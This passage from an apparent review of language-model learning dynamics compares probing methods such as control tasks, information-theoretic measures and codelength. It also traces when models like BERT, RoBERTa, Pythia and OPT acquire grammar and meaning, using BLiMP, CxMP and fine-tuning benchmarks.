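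Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured it on ELMo, an LSTM-based model from 2018. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first LSTM layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

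The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorize most of the random tags. That probe's high score on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo has organized words by part of speech. Chiang and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using linear classifiers.

The amount a probe memorizes also depends on the vectors. With the same linear probe, accuracy on random tags was 71.2% for ELMo's first layer and 65.2% for its second. Checkpoints could differ in the same way, so a probe's score could rise during training because words became easier to identify from their vectors, even if the model's representation of grammar didn't change. Running the control task at every checkpoint would show whether this happened.

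Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so nothing can do better than a lookup table. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since people learn much of their language, including its words, by memorizing.

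In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but another check suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. A word's vector usually identifies the word, which is most of what the control task requires.

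Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. These probes could score well just by detecting a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

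### Information and ease of extraction

A more basic objection by Pimentel and colleagues is that representations never contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *T* be the linguistic label, *S* the sentence and *R* the model's representations of it. Then

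$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \le I(T;S)$$

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains once the representations are known. The inequality holds because the model computes *R* from *S* alone, and processing cannot add information. If different sentences also always get different vectors, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from the vectors. No information has then been lost either, and the two sides are equal.

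The same argument applies to a network with random parameters, provided its vectors are distinct. By this measure, every checkpoint from the first update on contains the same information about grammar. The argument also supports using large probes, because a probe's error gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound.

Across eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors yielded more information about part of speech in only five languages. They yielded more about grammatical relations in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12%. Knowing the word is usually enough to guess its part of speech, so early improvement on that task is weak evidence that a model has learned to use context. The RoBERTa study includes fixed-vector baselines to check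 for this.

Liu and colleagues accept the mathematics but use "knowledge" to mean information arranged so that a simple classifier can extract it. In their pilot, larger classifiers sometimes scored almost as high on an untrained RoBERTa as on any checkpoint. A timeline based on such probes would therefore show little learning and could not explain why later checkpoints do better after fine-tuning.

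This reply is convincing, but "easy to extract" needs a definition. Pimentel and colleagues recognized ease of extraction as a reasonable aim and called for a more rigorous way to measure it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, supplied one by limiting how many labelled examples the probe gets:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

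Here *d*ₙ is a set of *N* labelled examples, and each *H* is the average surprise, in bits, of the true labels under a learner trained on those examples. The difference measures how much the representations help that learner. It is zero with no examples. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough probe, it approaches ordinary mutual information, which recovers the 2020 result. Between these extremes, processing can help, so a trained checkpoint can score higher than an untrained one. Processing can also hurt, as when a probe trained on very few examples overfitted BERT's vectors and did worse than guessing from label frequencies.

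### Codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures in bits how easily a property can be extracted from a model's vectors. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags. She wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely tags, each would take log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9, that tag takes only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits.

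Bob does not have the probe, however, so Alice must send that too. A probe that has memorized thousands of words takes more bits to describe than one that follows a simple pattern. The codelength is the total cost of the labels and the probe. In the variational version, it is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma)$$

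The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels *y* given the vectors *x*. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the probe. The method learns a distribution β over possible values of the probe's weights θ, rather than an exact value for each weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far β departs from γ, a distribution fixed in advance that favours weights near zero. Weights that can stay near zero, or need not be precise, take few bits to encode. Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, so a more complex probe is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds.

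Voita and Titov also tested an online version, in which Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small batch of labels, she and the receiver each train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next, larger batch. If the probe learns from few examples, the later batches take fewer bits to send. The two versions gave similar results.

They applied codelength to the control task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Codelengths are in kilobits, from the variational version.

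| Vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags had a far longer codelength. Codelength also ranked ELMo's two LSTM layers in the same order whichever random seed the probe used, while the ranking by accuracy changed with the seed.

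Codelength also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does, which makes it better suited to comparing an early checkpoint with a late one. When Voita and Titov replaced all the weights above ELMo's word embeddings with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy on the first LSTM layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while codelength rose by 31%, from 209 to 273 kilobits.

### Nine tasks across five BERT runs

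*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) applied codelength to the pre-training checkpoints of MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT reproductions. These checkpoints cover five seeds over 2 million updates, but the first one after initialization came at 20,000 updates, when scores on many tasks were already close to final. The team therefore restarted training from the five original initializations and saved 29 extra checkpoints per seed during the first 20,000 updates. They had to reconstruct the training text, so their models saw similar but not identical data. The results from the two sets of checkpoints followed the same course where they overlapped, between 20,000 and 40,000 updates.

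The study covers 290 models, with 29 official and 29 new checkpoints for each of five seeds. Training a linear probe on each model for each of nine tasks makes 2,610 probing runs. As in the RoBERTa study, each probe takes a weighted mix of all layers as input. It must predict the label from each token individually, even when the label belongs to a whole text. For example, it should predict "positive" from the vector of every token in a positive film review.

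The team scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On most tasks, scores rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 updates and slowly after that.

| Task | Course of the F1 score |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic of a newsgroup post | above 90% of the final score by about 10,000 updates |
| Semantic tags for words | similar, but more variable |
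| Grammatical dependencies, coreference | most gains by 10,000, then a slow rise until about 100,000 |
| Named entities | still rising after 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | early growth, then a further small gain after 100,000 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | mostly near the 50% baseline, with some improvement after 100,000 |

The first 10,000 updates make up 0.5% of the run and cover about 133 million tokens. These runs processed about 13,000 tokens per update, a tenth as many as the RoBERTa run, so step counts from the two studies are not directly comparable. The steep phase falls within the learning-rate warm-up, so a different schedule might shift it.

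Topic has no fixed place in the order of learning, since it came early in BERT but late in the LSTM, and the two tests were very different. The BERT probe sorts posts into 20 newsgroups, which may take only a few telling words, and it came to rely on the model's lower layers. The LSTM study used 100 Wikipedia articles and compared the model's hidden states with those of a tagger.

Scores for individual labels help explain the later gains. Most parts of speech levelled off by 10,000 updates, but nouns kept improving. Among named entities, times and numbers settled early, while people, organizations, events and products improved for much longer. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute these gains to open-domain knowledge. A model can recognize a number from its form, but it may not be able to label a company's name correctly unless that name appeared in its training data. Named-entity recognition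 therefore partly tests factual knowledge, which fits its late improvement in the WikiText-103 run.

Performance on grammar also kept improving after 10,000 updates. It leveled off at about 100,000 updates for relations between clauses and later still for relations involving modifiers. Performance on sentiment and inference improved at about the same time. The team suggests that the model was learning to connect words over longer distances, but the study is correlational and does not test this.

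Scores on text from other sources, such as tweets and telephone conversations, were lower but changed in much the same way during pre-training. The team found no phase in which only these scores improved.

### Changes after the scores level off

Even the untrained models scored above 60% F1 on part of speech and coreference, probably because the probes memorized words. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore report codelength as a share of the same model's codelength before training. This share broadly confirmed the order of the F1 scores, but it kept falling for part of speech after F1 had levelled off. It also fell for coreference, question answering and inference, where F1 improved only slightly. The models' vectors were becoming easier to map to the right labels, even though the probes gave few more correct answers.

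The team also tracked where in the vectors each probe found its information. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and a linear probe uses only some directions among them, which together form a subspace. To compare two probes, the team calculated the principal angles between their subspaces:

$$\mathrm{SSA}(A,B) = \arccos(\sigma), \qquad \sigma = \text{singular values of } Q_A^{\top} Q_B$$

*Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ are sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. An angle of 0° means that the probes use the same direction, and 90° means that their directions are perpendicular.

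During the steep phase, each task's subspace turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. Towards the end of training, it still turned by 5° to 20°. The early checkpoints in this phase are 1,000 updates apart, while the official ones are on average about 70,000 apart, so the rotation per update fell much more than the rotation per checkpoint.

The angles between seeds were always above 80°, although the scores hardly differed. Models can therefore learn the same distinctions equally well but represent them in almost unrelated directions. This is unsurprising because training doesn't tie nouns or verbs to a particular direction.

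The subspaces for related tasks overlapped, strongly for part of speech and grammatical dependencies and to some extent for question answering and inference. The overlap was greatest between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 updates and then decreased.

The layers most useful to the probes also changed, starting in the lower half of the network and moving upwards until about 10,000 updates. The most useful layers then began to differ between tasks, and they settled only by about 500,000 updates. By then, the middle layers were most useful for syntax, lower layers for topic, and higher layers for sentiment and inference. A similar shift in ALBERT could explain the decline in its eighth-layer score for semantic roles.

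The probes' simplicity limits these results. A linear probe barely solves question answering, so its flat curve is weak evidence of when BERT acquires the relevant information. Larger probes might extract more information, but the team kept them linear because the angles between subspaces are only defined for linear probes.

### Other kinds of model

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues expected larger, left-to-right models to learn in a similar way but could not check, because scores had already levelled off at the earliest of the public checkpoints they tried. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used earlier checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a left-to-right model with a billion parameters. Its accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, less than 2% of the way through training, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion. BERT's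 probes had made most of their gains by 133 million tokens, when Pythia was still near chance. But Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per update, so it had made only about 64 updates by then, compared with BERT's 10,000. The tests also differ, since choosing the right verb form requires more than having vectors from which a probe can read parts of speech.

A similar early phase appears in models trained on recorded speech. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) probed checkpoints of six models. In one, a Wav2Vec2 model, the representations came to match the acoustics of speech much more closely in the first 10,000 updates, and this measure was the first to reach its maximum. At around 10,000 updates, most of the linguistic probes began to score higher on this model than on a baseline trained on sounds other than speech.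 This baseline is stricter than an untrained network because it also rules out gains from learning to represent sound in general.

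## Grammar tests with sentence pairs during training

Researchers can use sentence pairs to test when a model begins to score grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones, without training a classifier. During training, mostly the same BLiMP sets are easy or hard for models that differ in seed, size and training text. The models get most kinds of agreement right early, but on some sets they keep scoring the ungrammatical sentence higher until training ends. Scores on pairs that test sentence meaning keep rising long after the average grammar score has levelled off.

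### The order of phenomena across models

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, trained left-to-right models on about 3 billion words of Wikipedia and books and tested their checkpoints on BLiMP. Four of the models were versions of GPT-2 reduced to 4 layers, differing only in their random seeds. Another had the 12 layers of the standard small GPT-2, and two used a different architecture, Transformer-XL.

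BLiMP gives each checkpoint 67 accuracies, one for each set of sentence pairs. The team compared two checkpoints by calculating the Pearson correlation between their accuracies. The correlation is high when the same sets are easy or hard for both models, even if one model is better overall. For example, if one model scores 90%, 70% and 40% on three sets and another scores 80%, 60% and 30%, the correlation is 1, because the second model scores exactly 10 points lower on every set.

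The correlation between the four seeds was zero before training and very high by 10,000 updates, when the models still predicted text poorly. The 12-layer model learned at a different pace, so the team compared it with the small models at points of equal perplexity and found a correlation above 0.9. Agreement on individual pairs was also high, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

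Changing the training text had more effect than changing the seed. Small models trained on web pages, film subtitles or news correlated less with the original models, though the gap narrowed during training.

Choshen and colleagues also compared the small model with fixed checkpoints of the 12-layer one. The correlation peaked when the two had about the same average accuracy and fell once the small model had overtaken the checkpoint. The team infers that neural language models learn grammatical phenomena in roughly the same order, so a model's average score predicts which ones it has learned. Two 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it, did not correlate highly with the small GPT-2 even when the averages matched, so testing on BLiMP's pairs does not produce the same order in every kind of model. The evidence covers only the lower part of the accuracy range, however,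 because the small GPT-2 never averaged above 67%.

Accuracy rose gradually to a median of 85% on sets that test word forms, such as agreement, but stayed near chance on those that test the boundary between syntax and meaning. RoBERTa models show a similar spread. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 and 10 million words of training text, while island effects, the limits on which parts of a sentence a question can be about, took up to 100 million words to learn.

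### From word frequency to wider context

Choshen and colleagues compared the small GPT-2 with much simpler models to find out what it relied on at each point in training. The simplest, a unigram model, uses only word frequencies. It scored 100% on seven BLiMP sets, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight. Where it scored 0%, the ungrammatical sentence always had the more frequent words.

Reflexive pronouns show how such a shortcut works. In a pair such as "Anna thinks that she left" and "Anna thinks that herself left", choosing the more common pronoun always gives the right answer. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024, *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*) cite a web corpus in which "her" occurs about 1.5 million times and "herself" about 57,000 times. A perfect score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. The small GPT-2 did well on it at first and then got worse, perhaps because it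 stopped relying on frequency before it had learned the rule. The models Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested stayed almost perfect throughout.

At its first checkpoints, the small GPT-2 solved six of the eight sets that the unigram model solved. It also solved four of the eight sets on which the unigram model scored 0%, so it was already using more than word frequency. Its results soon became less similar to the unigram model's.

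The team then trained two versions of the small GPT-2 that could not use word order. One averaged over all the preceding words, and the other over only the last five. Early in training, the normal model resembled these two more than it resembled n-gram models, which use the last few words in order. Later it resembled the n-gram models more, though that resemblance had also peaked early and was declining. It also came to resemble the five-word version less than the all-words version, as one would expect if it was drawing on more distant context.

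These comparisons suggest that language models rely first on word frequency, then on nearby words in any order, then on short sequences, and finally on wider structure. The last stage is the least certain, because the main evidence for it is that the simpler models stopped matching. Correlation also shows only that two models do poorly on the same sets, and they could do so for different reasons. The correlation with human accuracy rose during training but stayed below 0.5.

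### What an average score hides

Bunzeck and Zarrieß looked at each of the 67 curves separately. They tested four small Llama-style models with 3 to 11 million parameters and six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion. Each model had 19 checkpoints from a single pass through its training text, ten of them from the first tenth of that pass. When they averaged the curves by phenomenon, the largest Pythia made most of its gains in the first 4% to 5% of training, which resembles RoBERTa's early rise on BLiMP.

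The separate curves were less orderly. Of the Pythia models' curves, 46% rose quickly and levelled off, but 22% fell, peaked and declined, or never settled. For the small Llama models, the shares were 33% and 27%. These percentages are approximate because Bunzeck and Zarrieß sorted the curves by eye, with the help of fitted polynomials. They also found that, within one phenomenon, one set could rise as another fell. If one set climbs from 40% to 80% while another drops from 80% to 40%, their average stays at 60%.

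A general preference for one word can produce such opposite results. Take two invented pairs:

- "Anna knew that the boy saw Tom" is right, and "Anna knew who the boy saw Tom" is wrong.
- "Anna knew who the boy saw" is right, and "Anna knew that the boy saw" is wrong.

A model that always favours "that" after a verb gets the first pair right and the second wrong. BLiMP has sets of both kinds, including versions with more words in between. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text, repeated 20 times. On the longer versions, it scored 97.5% where "that" was right and 23.8% where "who" or a similar word was right. These scores look more like a bias towards "that" than the partial knowledge of a rule that their mean of about 61% would suggest.

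Training on more text does not fix every weakness. Renduchintala and Bhatia found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2% on BLiMP overall. On one set of reflexives it scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. That set contrasts sentences like "It's himself that John criticized" with "It's himself that criticized John". A GPT-2 trained on up to 10 billion tokens improved on this set early in training and then gradually got worse.

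### Early mistakes that persist

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, asked when such failures begin. They trained a 12-layer version of OPT, a left-to-right model from Meta, on the 100 million words of BabyLM, a collection meant to be closer to what a child encounters. For every BLiMP set, they measured the difference in the model's perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and averaged it over the first 30% of checkpoints and again over the last 30%.

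| Lower perplexity on | Number of sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences, early and late | 34 | passives; five of eight determiner–noun agreement sets |
| Ungrammatical sentences early, grammatical ones late | 9 | gender and number of reflexives; ellipsis; the other three determiner–noun sets |
| Ungrammatical sentences, early and late | 24 | five of eight island sets; four of seven other sets on reflexives; both sets where "who" should beat "that" |

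No set went from right to wrong. By the last five checkpoints, the model had corrected one of the 24, on agreement with irregular plurals, but it never corrected the other 23. Most preferences, right or wrong, formed by about update 6,000 of 30,800. Manna and colleagues suggest that these early updates are a formative period in which the model settles on the wrong answer for some phenomena and then has trouble unlearning it.

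Manna and colleagues attribute this to the early model behaving roughly like a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, while "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but the error becomes clear only at the end, where the final "to" has no object. In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. Using counts from that corpus, they calculated a bigram perplexity of 1,351 for the grammatical sentence and 96 for the ungrammatical one. The frequent pair "is about" strongly favors the wrong sentence at first, and the evidence at the end of the sentence is weaker and takes the model longer to learn.

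The team judged that this account correctly predicts the outcome for 12 of the 14 testable sets that the model got wrong, and for all 30 that it got right. They judged this by inspecting the sentences, already knowing the model's results, and had not yet built the bigram model needed to test the idea properly. They also excluded another 14 sets, nine because the difference in perplexity was small and five because the pairs were badly controlled. One of the five contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to". "Gone to" is far more common than "saluted", but the grammar did not require such a rare verb. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) likewise criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure.

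The timing may also depend on how the team trained the model. In their listed settings, the learning rate rises for 32,000 updates, but the run was shorter than that, so the rate never reached its intended peak. At update 6,000 it was under a fifth of that peak. A model trained on an ordinary schedule might correct more of its early errors. The team also used only one seed.

Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a GPT-2 with the same number of layers as OPT on a similar amount of text. It scored below 50% on nine sets, eight of which are among the 24 that OPT got wrong both early and late in training. But it scored above 90% on four others of the 24, including 98.5% on a set of reflexives. Some failures therefore recur across models, while others may come from the training text, the training settings or the measure used. Manna and colleagues add up perplexities over a whole set, so a few very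 unlikely sentences can outweigh many correct pairs, whereas accuracy counts every pair equally.

Renduchintala and Bhatia also tested whether a shortage of examples caused the nine failures. For each set, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the training text with documents containing sentences of the relevant type, about 3,000 in all. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine sets. On the "It's himself" sentences it went from 37.2% to 78.9%, and about 30 example sentences were enough to reach 72.3%. The exception was a set where a reflexive must agree with the subject rather than a closer noun.

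A model of this size can therefore do much better on most of these sets if its training text includes the right examples. It is less clear whether the model learns the rule, because the added sentences followed the same templates as the test. Scores also varied between runs. On one set, where the baseline was 20.9%, accuracy ranged from 26% to 45% in models that had received examples for other sets. The smaller gains, of 12 to 18 points, could partly reflect that variation. Because the examples were in the training text from the start, the experiment does not show how easily a model can recover after learning a wrong answer.

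### Phrases the model has and has not encountered

Some early errors quickly become less common. In a study of small Llama-style models, accuracy on one determiner–noun set rose from 17% at update 200 to 90% by update 2,000. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used such rises to ask whether a model succeeds first on phrases it has seen and only later on new ones.

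In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new examples of the same task. Researchers usually study it with a fixed training set that the network goes through many times. Pre-training on raw text has no labelled grammar examples to divide into training and test sets, so Muckatira and colleagues made a substitute from the text itself.

Each BLiMP pair was reduced to the shortest stretch that contains the error and the context needed to recognize it. In "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the critical phrases are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. Otherwise it counted as unexposed, though the training text might still have contained other examples of the same rule.

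The main model had 60 million parameters and trained for 2,000 updates, or about 200 million tokens, with three seeds. The lag is the difference between the first checkpoints at which each group reaches an absolute threshold of 80%:

$$\Delta t = t_{\text{unexposed}}(80\%) - t_{\text{exposed}}(80\%)$$

Checkpoints were 100 updates apart, so the lags are rounded to that interval.

| BLiMP set | Example | Lag for each seed, in updates |
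|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject–verb agreement, verb changes | Paula references / reference Robert | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject–verb agreement, noun changes | The students / student perform | 300, 900, threshold not reached |
| Irregular verbs | The mushroom went / gone bad | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences with "there" | There is soon / willing to be a cat existing | 500, 400, 400 |

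At roughly 100,000 tokens per update, a lag of 500 updates is about 50 million tokens. To check whether the group sizes caused the lag, the team divided each set at random 1,000 times, keeping the same group sizes. Random divisions rarely produced lags as long as the real ones. Models with 35 and 130 million parameters generally showed the same pattern.

The result applies to a small part of BLiMP. The team dropped sets that the model learned too early or never learned, those with no suitable critical phrase, those with too few exposed pairs, and those where the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. This left six of the 67 sets. One of the six, also on determiners and nouns, showed no lag with any seed, and the team left it out of the main analysis. Counting that set, the lag appeared in five of the six eligible sets.

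Word frequency could explain part of the lag. Phrases that occur word for word in the training text tend to consist of common words, which a model learns sooner. "This sketch" may be easier than an unexposed phrase because "sketch" is a more familiar noun. Random divisions do not control for this, since they mix common and rare words in both groups. Comparing exposed and unexposed pairs whose individual words are equally frequent would be a stronger test. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase appears at any point in training, even if it first appears after the model has begun to get the pair right.

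Still, accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 80%, usually within a few hundred updates of when accuracy on exposed pairs did, so the model was not just repeating phrases from its training text. The training loss fell smoothly over the same period and did not show when the model began to apply each kind of agreement to new phrases.

### Pairs that test meaning

A model can recognize that a sentence is grammatical without being able to identify who did what in it. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests this with about 43,000 pairs covering nine constructions, which are sentence patterns that carry a meaning of their own. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that Emma is harder to help. Each item gives a sentence with the construction, followed by a plausible and an implausible version of a second sentence. As in BLiMP, the model must give the correct version, here the plausible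 one, the higher score.

One item starts with "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt." It continues with either "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna" or "The one who provided the receipt is Nancy." A left-to-right model only has to assign "Gianna" a higher probability than "Nancy" at the end, which it can do in several ways without understanding the first sentence. The benchmark therefore includes a version with the names switched and a second question about who received the receipt. The last two columns show how two shortcuts would score.

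| First sentence | Question | Answer | Always choose Gianna | Always choose the first person named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. | Who provided it? | Gianna | right | right |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. | Who provided it? | Nancy | wrong | right |
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. | Who received it? | Nancy | wrong | wrong |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. | Who received it? | Gianna | right | wrong |

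A model using either shortcut answers the original item correctly. Switching the names exposes only the first shortcut, so the test must also ask the other question to expose the second. Over all four items, a model using either shortcut scores 50%, and only a model that works out the roles gets all four right.

Oba and Sugawara used CxMP and BLiMP to test checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a left-to-right model. Both versions reached about 80% on BLiMP by roughly 50 billion tokens, 1% of the larger model's training, and then gained only one or two points. CxMP scores began to rise at around 10 billion tokens and were still improving at the end of training.

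The checkpoints also show when the models relied on shortcuts. Oba and Sugawara measured the gaps in accuracy between original and switched items and between the two questions. Both gaps were small at first, grew, and shrank again towards the end. A small gap can mean either guessing or understanding, but accuracy was near chance early on and higher later. Oba and Sugawara conclude that the models first answered randomly, then used simple heuristics, and later made more accurate judgments.

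The gap between original and switched items was largest for common nouns, as in "The student taught the teacher English", where the switched roles go against what usually happens. With first names, this gap might not reveal some shortcuts. For example, a preference for Gianna over Nancy would largely cancel out across many random pairs of names, even if such preferences decided most individual answers.

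CxMP scores may rise late partly because of the test's format, and not only because models are slow to understand the constructions. BLiMP pairs are single sentences, while a CxMP item requires the model to connect people across two sentences and interpret a phrase like "the one who provided". A control with the same format but a simpler first sentence, such as "Gianna is tall and Nancy is short", would show how much of the delay comes from the format. The items are mostly sound. In a check of 896 items, at least two of three native speakers chose the intended answer 96.7% of the time, though only 67.9% of the time for the construction in "kicked at the ball".

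Even large models rely partly on the particular words in a sentence. When Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words with invented ones, the scores of Llama-3.1 70B dropped sharply, to slightly above chance. GPT-5, which they tested by prompting, was accurate on most constructions with ordinary words.

### Masked models

Apart from the RoBERTa results, all the timelines above come from left-to-right models. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that researchers have increasingly used GPT-style models to evaluate syntax, following the success of such models elsewhere. The main BLiMP timelines for masked models come from the RoBERTa run and a BERT run in which the score rose suddenly.

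Fully trained masked models do well on these tests for their size. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, finds that models using context on both sides tend to outperform left-to-right ones on BLiMP. On CxMP, Oba and Sugawara measured 57.3% for RoBERTa-base and 67.4% for RoBERTa-large, compared with 54.4% for a larger Pythia model with 410 million parameters. RoBERTa-base learns most of BLiMP early but ends training not far above chance on the constructions in CxMP.

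Misleading word pairs may affect masked models differently from left-to-right models. When "irritating" is hidden in "Patrick is ____ to talk to", a masked model can use the end of the sentence, where the object of "to" is missing, while a left-to-right model has to predict the word before reaching that clue. But masked models can also fail on individual phenomena. Bunzeck and Zarrieß point to a masked model with 5 million parameters, trained on language addressed to children, that never learned island effects or reflexive agreement well; its accuracy on both peaked early and then declined.

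## Fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints on benchmarks

Fine-tuned RoBERTa checkpoints come close to their best scores on simple benchmarks early in pre-training, and later on some benchmarks that need commonsense. Probes and sentence pairs show a similar order. But a high score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the checkpoint already had the ability, because the labelled examples can teach the model the task.

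### Eight benchmarks on one RoBERTa run

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 checkpoints from their main run on eight tasks. They expected each benchmark to draw on several kinds of knowledge, whereas a probe usually targets one.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Reaches 97% of its best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is a sentence acceptable? | 8,500 | at 16% of pre-training |
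| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 67,000 | at 32% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,600 | middle |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 393,000 | middle |
| WNLI | The same, for Winograd schemas | 634 | middle |
| SQuAD | Which words in a passage answer a question? | 88,000 | middle |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a statement about an article? | 101,000 | late |
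| WSC | What does a pronoun refer to? | 554 | latest |

"Middle" here means after the linguistic suites and before the tests of facts and commonsense. CoLA reached its mark slightly before LKT (20%), and SST-2 slightly before BLiMP (36%). These differences mean little, because 14 checkpoints spread evenly over the run would be about 70,000 updates apart, or 7% of pre-training. WSC took longer than any of the probes. Liu and colleagues infer that pre-training kept adding something useful for WSC that their probes don't test.

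For the five tasks that involve classifying sentences or sentence pairs, the team fine-tuned every checkpoint for three passes through the labelled examples at a learning rate of 0.00002. They suspect that these fixed settings lowered the scores of the official RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned in the same way. The settings may also have suited some checkpoints better than others, which would distort the curves.

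### Pairs of benchmarks with the same format

The eight tasks include two pairs that share a format but differ in how much commonsense they need. MNLI and WNLI both test inference, but in WNLI the answer depends on what a pronoun refers to. For example, "Mary gave Ann the plant because she was moving abroad" supports "Mary was moving abroad", but recognizing this requires knowing why people give plants away. SQuAD and ReCoRD both test question answering from a passage, but ReCoRD's designers chose questions that need more commonsense.

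Liu and colleagues predicted that WNLI would need more pre-training than MNLI, and ReCoRD more than SQuAD. Both predictions were right.

The comparison between SQuAD and ReCoRD is more convincing because the two have similar numbers of training examples. However, the fine-tuning learning rate was 0.00003 for SQuAD and 0.00001 for ReCoRD, and a lower rate generally keeps the model closer to the checkpoint. ReCoRD scores may therefore depend more on pre-training for a reason unrelated to commonsense. Fine-tuning both tasks at both rates would test this.

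WNLI is a poor benchmark to pair with MNLI, which has about 600 times as many training examples. WNLI's development set, the labelled examples researchers score models on when the test labels are secret, has only 71 items, so one answer changes accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. GLUE's creators also warn that some second sentences appear in both the training and development sets, so a model that memorizes the training labels can get the matching development items wrong. BERT's developers left WNLI out of their GLUE average in 2018, and many later studies have done the same.

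WSC has a similar problem because its SuperGLUE development set has only 104 items. If the best checkpoint scores 65%, the 97% mark is 63%, which is only two fewer correct answers. The standard error of a single score is nearly five answers, so chance could easily determine which checkpoint reaches the mark first. ReCoRD has about 10,000 development items, so its late rise is much better evidence that some benchmarks benefit from long pre-training.

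### GLUE timelines for ALBERT, BERT and ELECTRA

Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of their ALBERT model on GLUE, taken every 50,000 pre-training updates. The average score on eight tasks, excluding WNLI, was 80.23 after 250,000 updates and 81.50 after a million, so the last three quarters of pre-training added 1.27 points. Chiang and colleagues conclude that ALBERT acquires most of its capability for such tasks early, and that the later gains may be too small to justify the extra pre-training.

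ALBERT's batches had 512 sequences, twice as many as those in the RoBERTa run. After 250,000 updates, a quarter of its run, ALBERT had therefore already processed as many sequences as RoBERTa had halfway through its own.

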